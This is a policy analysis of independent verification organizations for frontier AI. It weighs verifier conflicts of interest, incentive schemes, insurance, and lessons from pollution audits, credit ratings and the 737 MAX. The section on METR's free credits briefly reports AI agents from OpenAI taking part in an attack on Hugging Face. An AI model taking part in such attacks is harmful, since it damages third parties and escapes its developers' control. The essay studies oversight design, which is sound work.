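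The proposal before Minnesota's House of Representatives follows Fathom's general model, with legal protection as an option. IVOs could withdraw the seal from models that fell below the standard, and an IVO that lost its independence from industry would lose its license.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, proposed a purely voluntary scheme. It required IVOs to have a license from the state's information technology agency but didn't require developers to hire one. It offered developers no legal protection, so the reward for being verified would have had to come from customers. An IVO would have had to withdraw verification from a developer that refused to make corrections, but the bill included no fine for cheating.

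Under the bill, each IVO would have reported every year on its methods, its overall results and the systems it had verified, and the state would have published redacted versions. TRUSTe's history suggests these reports would have been valuable, because researchers could have used them to compare verified systems with others, much as Edelman did with websites. The comparison would be easier for common products such as hiring software than for frontier models, which have only a handful of developers.

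None of this became law. As enacted, SB 384 and its companion, HB 797, only direct the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate a framework for IVOs. In April, Fathom (2026) announced that the governor had signed the bills, said this made Virginia the first state to advance the IVO framework through legislation, and noted that they had passed by 84–14 and 40–0. Those votes show broad support for studying IVOs, but not necessarily for adopting the scheme.

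### Who would want the seal

Wilson expects the first demand to come from organizations that buy AI, such as public school systems and health-care purchasers. The history of ISO 14001 supports the idea that large buyers matter more than the public. Ford required its suppliers to get certified. Potoski and Prakash interviewed three plant managers, and only one described the certificate as a signal to consumers. Liston-Heyes and Heyes, in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, reviewed 20 years of studies and found that exporting encourages companies to adopt the standard, even after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

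But buyers would also influence which risks IVOs checked. Under Virginia's original bill, each IVO would have proposed the risks it wanted to verify. Buyers have little reason to pay extra for protection against catastrophes, so an IVO that depended on their demand would probably choose risks to child safety or medical errors over engineered pandemics. Checking for child safety problems and medical errors could be useful, but it wouldn't do much about the catastrophic risks that motivate the federal proposals.

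Insurers have a more direct interest in avoiding harm because they pay for it, and they could charge verified developers lower premiums. However, an insurer that has sold a $50 million policy loses $50 million whether the developer causes $50 million in harm or $5 billion. It would value a certificate that predicted ordinary claims, but would have no financial reason to care how far a disaster exceeded the policy. Insurers would also need evidence that verified developers cause fewer losses, which a new scheme can't yet provide.

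Governments have the best reason of any customer to pay for protection against catastrophes, because they are responsible for people who never use the product. They could require verification in their own contracts without requiring it of every developer. A single state's contracts may be too small to influence a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but federal contracts, or a requirement shared by many states, could have more influence.

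Governments can also reward members by making regulation easier for them. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes programs that offered companies with good environmental records faster permits, fewer inspections and smaller penalties. Frontier AI developers face few permit requirements or routine inspections, so most states have little regulatory relief to offer them. Illinois could let verification count toward its compulsory annual audit, if the IVO checked at least as much as the auditor would have. Reducing scrutiny of verified developers without that condition would repeat the mistake of treating a certificate as proof of safety.

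### Starting with volunteers

Supporters reply that a voluntary scheme is politically attainable and can be strengthened later. Fathom argues that states could start right away and that a federal authority could eventually take over setting goals and approving IVOs. That would make the scheme national, but not necessarily mandatory. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an IVO, so they couldn't opt out, but Congress hasn't passed it.

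The claim about politics is partly right. California's legislature passed SB 813 by large majorities only after its sponsor had removed most of what opponents disliked, and Virginia's legislature only approved a study. But Illinois enacted mandatory audits in the same year with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a legislature that settles for a voluntary scheme may be conceding more than it needs to.

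Some evidence suggests that voluntary measures can become mandatory. Safety frameworks were voluntary until California's SB 53 required large frontier developers to publish them, and the voluntary frameworks gave legislators a model to copy. Quality Digest reports that 87% of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, went beyond American regulation in 1988, but only 25% did in 2002. The code therefore didn't prevent stronger regulation, though legislators might have acted just as quickly without it.

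Privacy seals show that a voluntary scheme can also delay regulation. Edelman recounts that the companies that founded TRUSTe preferred private certification to the rules the Federal Trade Commission was threatening to make. In 1999 the commission endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. That same year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had helped found TRUSTe, told the commission that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation.

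A legislature could reduce this danger by writing the next stage into the original law. For example, the law could make verification compulsory for the largest developers after three years unless all of them had joined and repeat tests had confirmed the IVOs' findings. Careless developers then couldn't avoid hiring an IVO indefinitely by staying out. Connecticut's pilot has no such trigger and will end unless the legislature acts.

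## Verifiers chosen and paid by the developers they assess

Mandatory verification would stop a careless developer from staying out of the scheme, but not from looking for a lenient verifier. Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would hire its own IVO. The Institute for Law and AI considers this a key flaw, because an IVO that depends on a developer's money has a reason to go easy on it. *Outsider Oversight*, a paper on how to design AI audits, notes that companies in other fields have compromised their auditors by selecting, paying or employing them.

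The full argument depends on four claims:

- Developers choose and pay their verifier.
- They prefer a lenient one.
- They can switch if they get a strict one.
- The government can't detect leniency soon enough to stop it.

If all four are true, a strict verifier loses clients to lenient ones until it relaxes its standards or closes. Standards would fall to the lowest level that the government fails to notice, but not to nothing, because a verifier that approved everything would soon lose its license.

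Being able to choose its verifier can raise a developer's chance of a clean report even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of three honest IVOs has a 20% chance of missing it. A developer that hires one at random has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it could first learn how each would judge the model, perhaps by paying all three for small preliminary tests, it would have a 49% chance of finding at least one that would miss the fault, assuming their mistakes are independent.

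### How well the argument holds up

In every American scheme described so far, developers choose their own verifiers. Supporters defend this by saying that the government licenses the verifiers, so a developer can choose only among competent ones. Licensing keeps out frauds, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of the competent verifiers.

Developers sometimes have reason to want a strict IVO. It can find a fault before release and save them from a scandal, and some customers will trust it more. But it can also cost them far more than its fee. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a week and an IVO charges $30 million a year. If a critical report led the developer to delay the release by four weeks, it would lose $400 million, more than 13 times the fee. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on cost, but a developer in this position would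 care far more about the verdict than the fee.

Switching could also take months, because a new IVO would have to learn the developer's systems and satisfy its security rules. However, the FRONTIER Act sets no minimum length for an IVO's contract and doesn't require a developer to explain why it changed IVOs. Even if the developer never switches, an IVO that expects to lose its client may soften its report in advance.

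The most uncertain part is whether the government could detect leniency in time. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Officials may therefore have trouble telling a lenient test from an outdated one. But the U.S. House of Representatives bill would let officials demand an IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials. Together with repeat tests and planted faults, this access could expose a careless IVO well before a disaster, if the licensing office had the staff to use it.

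Rival verifiers would gain from exposing a lenient IVO, but they would normally see only its redacted report. To accuse it, they would also have to suggest that its client, a company they hope to work for, has an unsafe model. In a market with three IVOs, each might keep quiet about the others for fear of retaliation. An IVO that takes over a client can more easily discover what its predecessor missed, and a licensing rule could require it to report this to the government.

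The argument therefore identifies a real pressure, but how far standards would fall depends on how well the government checks.

### Paying verifiers to be vigilant

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators when it can't tell good ones from bad. Their model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, which compete in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster and usually wins, but it risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize.

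Regulators can be careful or careless. In the main example, a careful regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and it slows any company it catches to half the speed of a safe one. A careless regulator saves money but catches no unsafe companies. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how to behave. Over time, companies and regulators tend to copy whichever of their peers earn the most.

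The government can pay a regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches. Alternatively, the government can use what Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant" incentive, paying the regulator for every company it oversees but taking the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behavior. The table shows a regulator's profit if careful work costs an extra 1 unit and the government pays 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant incentive, careful regulator | Vigilant incentive, careless regulator |
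|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails in every row. Companies behave safely when they see a careful regulator, so the regulator has nobody to catch and can't recover its costs. Regulators therefore learn to be careless, and companies go back to taking risks.

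The vigilant incentive works when companies respond to the regulator, as in the bottom row. The government takes back the payment if companies take risks, so a regulator keeps it by being careful enough to deter them. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful work. A flat payment would not improve quality, because careless work would still be cheaper.

Even the vigilant incentive doesn't keep every regulator careful. If companies become safe whatever the regulator does, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2. Regulators then grow complacent, and unsafe companies can return.

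Whether safe development spreads also depends on the risk of disaster and on how much faster a company can work by skipping safety. In the main example, an unsafe company develops AI 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Without regulators, companies would mostly choose safety only if the chance of disaster were above about 78%, but society would be better off with safe companies at any risk above about 33%. (With a speed advantage of *s*, these thresholds are 1 − 1/(3*s*) and 1 − 1/*s*. The preprint has both inequalities backward, but its example fits these figures.) When careful regulators catch about 60% of unsafe companies, the companies' threshold moves close to society's.

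A 33% threshold is unacceptably high for a risk like an engineered pandemic. It is that high because the basic model assumes that a disaster harms only the company that causes it. When Bova and colleagues added harm to outsiders, the regulatory market became more valuable to society, but companies behaved the same way because they still ignored that harm. In this example, a company with a 5% chance of causing a pandemic would still skip its safety work unless regulators became much better at catching companies that do this or punished them more severely.

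The model also includes a government that regulates companies directly. If the government detects danger as well as careful private regulators do, it reduces risk more than they do because it never becomes careless. Bova and colleagues still prefer the market, since the government would also slow companies down when the risk was low enough for society to prefer speed. But they acknowledge that this concern matters less when disasters would do great harm to outsiders. For catastrophic risks, then, private regulators do better in the model only if they detect danger better than the government does, which Bova and colleagues don't try to show.

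Bova and colleagues also do not test the objection that companies choose their own verifiers, because their model assigns each company a regulator. They expect that in an open market, companies would probably pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favorably. They also leave out collusion and capture, and assume that regulators will join a scheme in which they could lose their income because of a client's misconduct.

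The most important simplification may be that the government always discovers when a regulator has missed something. If it discovers only a fraction *q* of these failures, a careless regulator usually keeps the payment, so the payment has to exceed 1/*q* times the extra cost of careful work. For example, if careful testing costs an extra $5 million a year per client, the payment must exceed $5 million when discovery is certain and $50 million when the chance of discovery is 10%.

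Bova and colleagues also warn that governments could create a bounty by accident, for example with a rating system that rewards verifiers for reporting more unsafe companies. Planted faults avoid this problem because they let officials measure a verifier's skill even when all its clients are careful.

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), a revised version of the study, tested smaller markets. Cutting the number of auditors to about 10 made no difference, but cutting the number of AI companies to about 10 weakened the benefits. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would probably contain even fewer companies.

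### Could a verifier afford to lose a client?

There is no official count of the companies that would need an IVO. Any figure is an estimate, because the bill counts spending on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, and companies don't normally publish that total.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, the developers that Kodama and Chen name, probably all qualify, because the bill adds up three years of revenue and spending and includes affiliates. All of Alphabet's revenue would therefore count for Google. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon easily pass the revenue test, and would qualify if they had also trained a large enough model and spent $10 billion on development. A reasonable estimate is that four to seven American companies qualify. Large Chinese developers that do business in the United States could raise the total.

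Whether an IVO could survive losing one of these clients depends on its fixed costs, such as secure facilities and a permanent research team. If those cost $30 million a year, and each client pays $30 million but costs $10 million to serve, each client contributes $20 million toward the fixed costs.

| Clients | Annual profit | Annual profit after losing one client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$10 million | −$30 million |
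| 2 | $10 million | −$10 million |
| 3 | $30 million | $10 million |

With six developers, the market could support two IVOs with three clients each, and either could survive losing one. Three IVOs with two clients each would all make money, but none could survive for long with only one. With four developers, even two IVOs would have just two clients each and face the same risk. A government that licensed more IVOs to increase competition could therefore make each of them more dependent on its clients.

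Higher fees would make it easier for an IVO to risk losing a client by being strict. If each developer paid $40 million, an IVO with two clients could lose one and still break even. The smallest company in the tier could afford this, since $40 million is about 2.4% of its average annual revenue. But IVOs competing for so few clients would be under pressure to cut their fees, which would remove this financial margin.

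An IVO would also depend less on the developers it assesses if it had other income, such as from selling compliance audits to smaller developers or working for banks and hospitals. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten the group's existence. A large consulting firm could also survive losing one verification contract, but it might sell the same developer other services worth much more, so the government would need to look at everything the developer pays the firm.

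To monitor some of these problems, the U.S. House of Representatives bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, barriers to new ones, and threats to their independence. The first report would be due a year after enactment, probably before most developers had hired an IVO, so the office would have little evidence to draw on.

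### METR's $400,000 in free credits

A verifier can depend on a developer without receiving a fee. OpenAI's agents had been involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and METR recently investigated. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run the company's models.

METR couldn't keep the credits as profit, so the credits gave it much less reason to please OpenAI than a $400,000 fee would have. There is also no evidence that they softened its findings. But an investigator who relies on donated credits may worry about getting more, and a developer could quietly limit an inquiry by offering fewer.

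The credits also paid for a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Such a model might miss the same things the agents had missed, or judge their behavior too generously. Another company's model could provide a useful check, but using it would mean sharing OpenAI's confidential records with a competitor.

A law could fix the funding problem cheaply by requiring developers to provide whatever computing power an inquiry reasonably needs. OpenAI would still pay, but it couldn't grant the credits as a favor. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs access to a developer's "systems", which might include free use of its models, though the bill doesn't specify who pays.

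### Changing who pays and who chooses

California's law, SB 813, lets an IVO charge "reasonable market rates" but forbids it to accept payment that depends on its findings. The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a similar rule that a developer "shall not condition any payment, or the amount of any payment, on the results", but this applies only to the annual compliance audit. The bill also forbids the developer and that auditor to have a financial interest in each other. It contains no such explicit rules for IVOs, whose judgments are harder to check. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and require them to report where their money comes from.

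Here is how the main remedies compare.

| Remedy | Could a developer still choose a lenient verifier? | Could it still punish a strict one? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on result-based pay | Yes | Yes, by not rehiring it | Protects only the current fee |
| Flat fee set by the government | Yes | Yes, by leaving | Verifiers can't compete on price, so leniency matters more |
| Pooled funding without assignment | Yes | Yes, by sending the money elsewhere | Industry may control the pool |
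| Fixed term without renewal | Yes, at the start | Only by warning other developers | Each new verifier must learn the systems |
| Verifier liability | Yes | Yes | A large judgment could bankrupt the verifier |
| Assignment by the government | No | No | Officials could play favorites |

A ban on result-based pay is worth having, but it leaves most of the pressure on an IVO to please its clients. In the earlier example, a client that stayed for five years would contribute $100 million toward the IVO's fixed costs. The IVO could receive its full fee for a critical report this year and still lose the client's business for the other four years.

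A flat fee wouldn't by itself make verifiers more careful, as Bova and colleagues' model shows. But it could help them be strict if the government set the fee high enough for a verifier to survive losing a client.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. A fund would give verifiers steadier income than philanthropy does. But if each developer chose its own verifier, verifiers would still depend on developers for work. Developers also shouldn't control the fund, because they could agree to cut off funding to a strict verifier that no single company could put out of business. A compulsory levy administered by an independent board would be safer.

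Rotation works best with a fixed term that the developer can't end early or renew. The IVO then gains nothing from pleasing that client, although it may still want a reputation for being easy to work with. With only three IVOs and three-year terms, a developer would return to its first IVO after nine years. Each new IVO would also know less about the developer's systems than the one it replaced. A few months of overlap would help it learn them and let it check the previous IVO's work.

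Making verifiers liable for negligence would give them a reason to be careful, but the FRONTIER Act protects them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. A more limited penalty could avoid bankrupting them. For example, the government could create a vigilant incentive by holding back a quarter of each fee for three years and keeping it if a repeat test found a fault that a competent IVO should have caught. The money shouldn't go back to the developer, because a developer that had misled its IVO would then profit from doing so.

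Assignment is the only remedy in the table that stops developers from choosing their verifier. Officials could also give more work to the IVOs that found the most planted faults, so that better testing would bring in more business, which it might not do when developers choose. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a related proposal for a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and handle their funding.

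The main danger in having officials assign verifiers is political. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about AI catastrophes. If an official assigned such a group to a developer, the developer might claim bias. If the official excluded every such group, the remaining evaluators might know less about catastrophic risk. A lottery among qualified IVOs, weighted by their test results, would leave officials less room for favoritism. The developer could object to a particular IVO for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest.

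Fathom concedes part of the case for assignment. It wants verification to be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms, and it thinks a competitive market suits voluntary verification better. It leaves open whether there should be only one IVO. A single IVO couldn't lose clients to a lenient rival, but the government would find it very hard to revoke the only license. Assigning each developer to one of two or three IVOs would avoid both problems.

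Independence also isn't enough if the law requires the wrong checks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A verifier assigned to employers, rather than chosen by them, would have had to follow the same law.

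### Making insurers pay for mistakes

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer that assessed it, but an insurer that was too lenient would risk its own money.

Suppose a developer must buy $1 billion of insurance, and its true chance of causing a loss that large is 1% a year. The insurer's expected cost is $10 million a year, so a careful insurer might charge $15 million. A lenient one that estimates the risk at 0.1% might charge $1.5 million and win the client, but it would lose an average of $8.5 million a year. An IVO that made the same mistake would lose nothing unless the government found out.

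Better safeguards that halved the risk could also save the developer several million dollars a year in premiums, and the insurer could refuse to cover a model without them. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that liability automatically grows with the risk and leaves the choice of safeguards to companies, which often know the cheapest effective ones.

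The institute argues in an article on the LawAI site that insurance can make customers more careful if they previously had too little reason to be, although people often worry that it makes them careless. A fireproof house also protects the neighbors, so owners tend to spend too little on fireproofing. A company that insures the whole street benefits from all of that protection, so it has a reason to encourage fireproofing.

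Insurance is a good answer to the conflict of interest, but it works only if courts would make developers pay for the harm they cause. Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* argues that under current law, developers are generally liable only if they neglected a well-established precaution that victims can prove would have prevented the harm. An insurer wouldn't charge for harm that its client would never have to pay for. A legislature that required insurance would therefore probably have to strengthen liability too.

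Thin data is a serious problem because insurers normally set prices from past claims, and frontier models have no history of catastrophic ones. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already asked regulators to let them limit their liability even for smaller risks, such as mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. If no insurer would sell the required cover, the mandate would amount to a ban on frontier development.

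An underpriced policy would also be hard to spot. If the risk of a claim is 1% a year, a lenient insurer has a 90% chance of going ten years without one. During that time it would look more successful than its careful rivals, and its managers might collect their bonuses and leave before the loss occurred.

Insurers also need many customers whose losses are independent. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup* illustrates this with flood policies that each cost £100 and have a 10% chance of a £600 claim. An insurer with 10 policies has about a 26% chance of losing money, because two claims would exceed the £1,000 it collects in premiums. With 100 policies, the chance is only about 2%. An insurer of frontier AI companies would have perhaps four to seven large customers, and one newly discovered attack might work on several of their models.

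Several proposals try to get around these limits:

- **A mutual.** Developers could insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that many large American law firms already do this, and argues that sharing liability would give AI companies a reason to monitor their rivals. But developers might not want to show rivals their secrets, and a small club could agree to overlook a weakness that all its members shared.
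- **Catastrophe bonds.** AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that a developer pay investors regular interest in return for money held in a separate company. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose that money. The cash would be there when needed, but a $1 billion bond would cover only 1% of a $100 billion disaster.
- **Government insurance.** Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory federal program that charges a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power it uses effectively. This doesn't require a history of claims. But if computing power alone set the fee, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one that trained a model of the same size.

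*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors mandatory insurance for catastrophes but not routine risks, provided by a specialized insurer or a mutual. It also favors banning pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer that insured itself would again be assessing its own work. The author has an email address at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, though the paper states that the company didn't fund the research.

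Insurance doesn't replace verifiers, because an insurer would still need someone to examine the models. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act argues that independent verification would help an insurance market develop. Insurance and verification could work together if the insurer, not the developer, chose and paid the IVO. The insurer would want an accurate report, because it could lose money if the report understated the risk and lose a customer if the report overstated it. But it would have no stake in losses above its policy limit, so the government would have to choose and pay a verifier itself for larger catastrophes.

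## What third-party inspection has done in other industries

The best evidence on whether inspectors become more honest when companies stop choosing and paying them comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this system for about half of 473 factories and compared them with the rest.

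### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The normal system had strict formal rules. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

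To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

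The experiment made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool instead of a payment from the factory.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

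False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the new system. The dishonesty therefore came mainly from how factories hired auditors, not from a few bad firms.

The factories also polluted less, with average pollution falling by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), or by 0.11 to 0.14 if a few extreme readings are capped. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the fall at 28%. But the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because honest inspection reduced pollution only at the dirtiest factories, where the regulator was likely to act on the results. A factory at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning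 or the loss of its electricity over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for a factory less than 50% above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues can't determine how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The rechecks may have had one too, because auditors became more accurate at factories in the old system after engineers had unexpectedly rechecked their work there.

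The changes probably also depended on one another. Without rechecking, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still invented the readings, and auditors known for leniency would still have attracted clients if assignment had not been random. So the Gujarat experiment is good evidence for the whole package but not for any one part of it. The FRONTIER Act would let officials repeat an IVO's assessment but would leave developers to choose and pay the IVO, and we can't tell from the experiment how well that combination would work.

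The reforms also did not bring in factories that avoided audits altogether. About 30% of factories filed no report in a given year under either system, even though they could be shut down for it. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits.

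In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that gives neither the auditors nor the regulator any choice. India's government issued national rules for environmental auditors in 2025, partly because almost half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant. According to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), companies may hire auditors or authorities may assign them, and the rules leave payment to later guidelines. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary from an exam-preparation site, instead describes random assignment. If companies can still hire their own auditors for official purposes, the national system lacks a central part of what worked in Gujarat.

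### Emissions tests in New York

Private garages in New York State test whether cars meet emissions rules. The state licenses the garages and fixes the price of a test, and drivers choose where to go. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 to see whether garages with more competitors were more lenient.

A garage has a good reason to be lenient, because it makes much more money from repairs than from tests, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjustment for the car's age, mileage and model. Since only 7% of cars failed, roughly one failing car in 80 would pass instead. The first competitor seemed to have about three times the average effect, and new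 garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove competition caused the leniency, because garages don't choose their locations at random. But two comparisons make it likely. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. The effect was also larger where cheating was easier. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes just before a test, but this also resets indicators that take many miles of driving to set again. The rules let cars from model years 1996 to 2000 pass with two indicators unset, but newer cars with only one. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

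This second comparison is encouraging for AI because a test that was harder to fake removed nearly all of the effect, even though drivers still chose and paid the garage. One older trick was to test a clean car in place of a dirty one. A developer could similarly give an IVO a safer version of the model it planned to release, so the IVO would need a way to confirm that the tested and released models were identical.

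Competition explained only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues estimate that it led to at least 39,000 extra passes, equal to about 2% of the number of failed tests. Earlier studies, mostly of an older kind of test, estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Drivers can travel farther than 0.2 miles to find a lenient garage, so the count of nearby competitors misses some of the competitive pressure.

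Licensing didn't remove the problem either. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. An AI licensing office could not easily match that level of enforcement.

### Three failures

The next three cases show how responsibility was divided in each and how inspection failed. They are histories rather than controlled studies, so they can't show how often inspection fails.

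| Case | Who chose the inspector? | Who paid? | Who checked the inspector? | Who was liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities before 2008 | The bank selling the securities | The same bank | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), without power over rating methods | Rating agencies, but they had strong legal defenses |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, under authority from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Boeing, as the inspectors' employer | A small FAA office | Boeing; the FAA was largely protected |
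| PIP breast implants | PIP | PIP | German authorities | PIP, which went bankrupt; courts disagreed about the inspector |

**Credit ratings.** Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. Some regulations allowed certain institutions to buy only highly rated investments, which gave private companies' grades legal force. A US Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. By 2010 they had downgraded many of the top-rated securities to junk.

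The Senate investigators blamed the agencies' pursuit of market share and pressure from banks, along with inaccurate models and too few staff. The pressure was strong because the agencies had few important clients. SEC staff reported in 2008 that 12 banks had arranged 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in a sample. Senator Carl Levin, who led the investigation, noted that the three largest agencies had doubled their revenue between 2002 and 2007 (*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, 2010).

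Older evidence on who pays is less clear. S&P charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, by which time Moody's was already charging the companies that issued the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's until it also began charging issuers, when the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer. But *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that ratings became relatively better at predicting default when issuers paid for them. Issuers may give an agency private information as well as money. An IVO's relationship with a developer could likewise make it both more lenient and better informed. This is a reason to guarantee access by law, so that the IVO doesn't have to earn it by being agreeable.

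More competition among credit rating agencies didn't clearly make their ratings more reliable. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn, which found that the arrival of a third major agency led to higher ratings. Licensing one more independent verification organization (IVO) may likewise fail to improve AI verification.

Government supervision was also weak. The law forbade the SEC to oversee the rating agencies' methods. In the *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010), Raiter, who ran S&P's home-mortgage ratings until 2005, put the lack of SEC oversight first among the causes of failure, though a former manager has an obvious reason to blame the regulator. An AI licensing office would be in much the same position if it could check an IVO's paperwork but not the quality of its tests.

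Liability came late for the credit rating agencies, which argued in court that their ratings were opinions protected by the First Amendment. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. When Congress made the agencies easier to sue in 2010, they refused to let issuers use their ratings in certain official documents. Their refusal threatened to freeze part of the market, so the SEC waived the requirement for those ratings. The episode supports a cap on damages for AI verifiers, but not the near-total immunity in the FRONTIER Act.

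Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane, but Boeing employees did much of the checking on the agency's behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, by November 2016 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the plane met the rules. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw Boeing's inspection unit, which had about 1,500 members.

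These inspectors were less independent than an IVO would be, because Boeing controlled their careers. A House committee's 2020 investigation obtained a survey in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. But independence alone might not have prevented the crashes. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and an international panel concluded in 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about the system to assess it independently. An outside inspector with the same incomplete information could have made the same mistake. The equivalent risk in AI is that a developer changes a model after its IVO has tested it, without explaining how much the change matters.

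The FAA had delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation by itself doesn't explain the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA relied too heavily on delegation for a new and dangerous feature that it didn't understand. Victims' families could sue Boeing, and in 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal fraud charge. But a 1984 Supreme Court decision largely protects the FAA from lawsuits over how it certifies aircraft.

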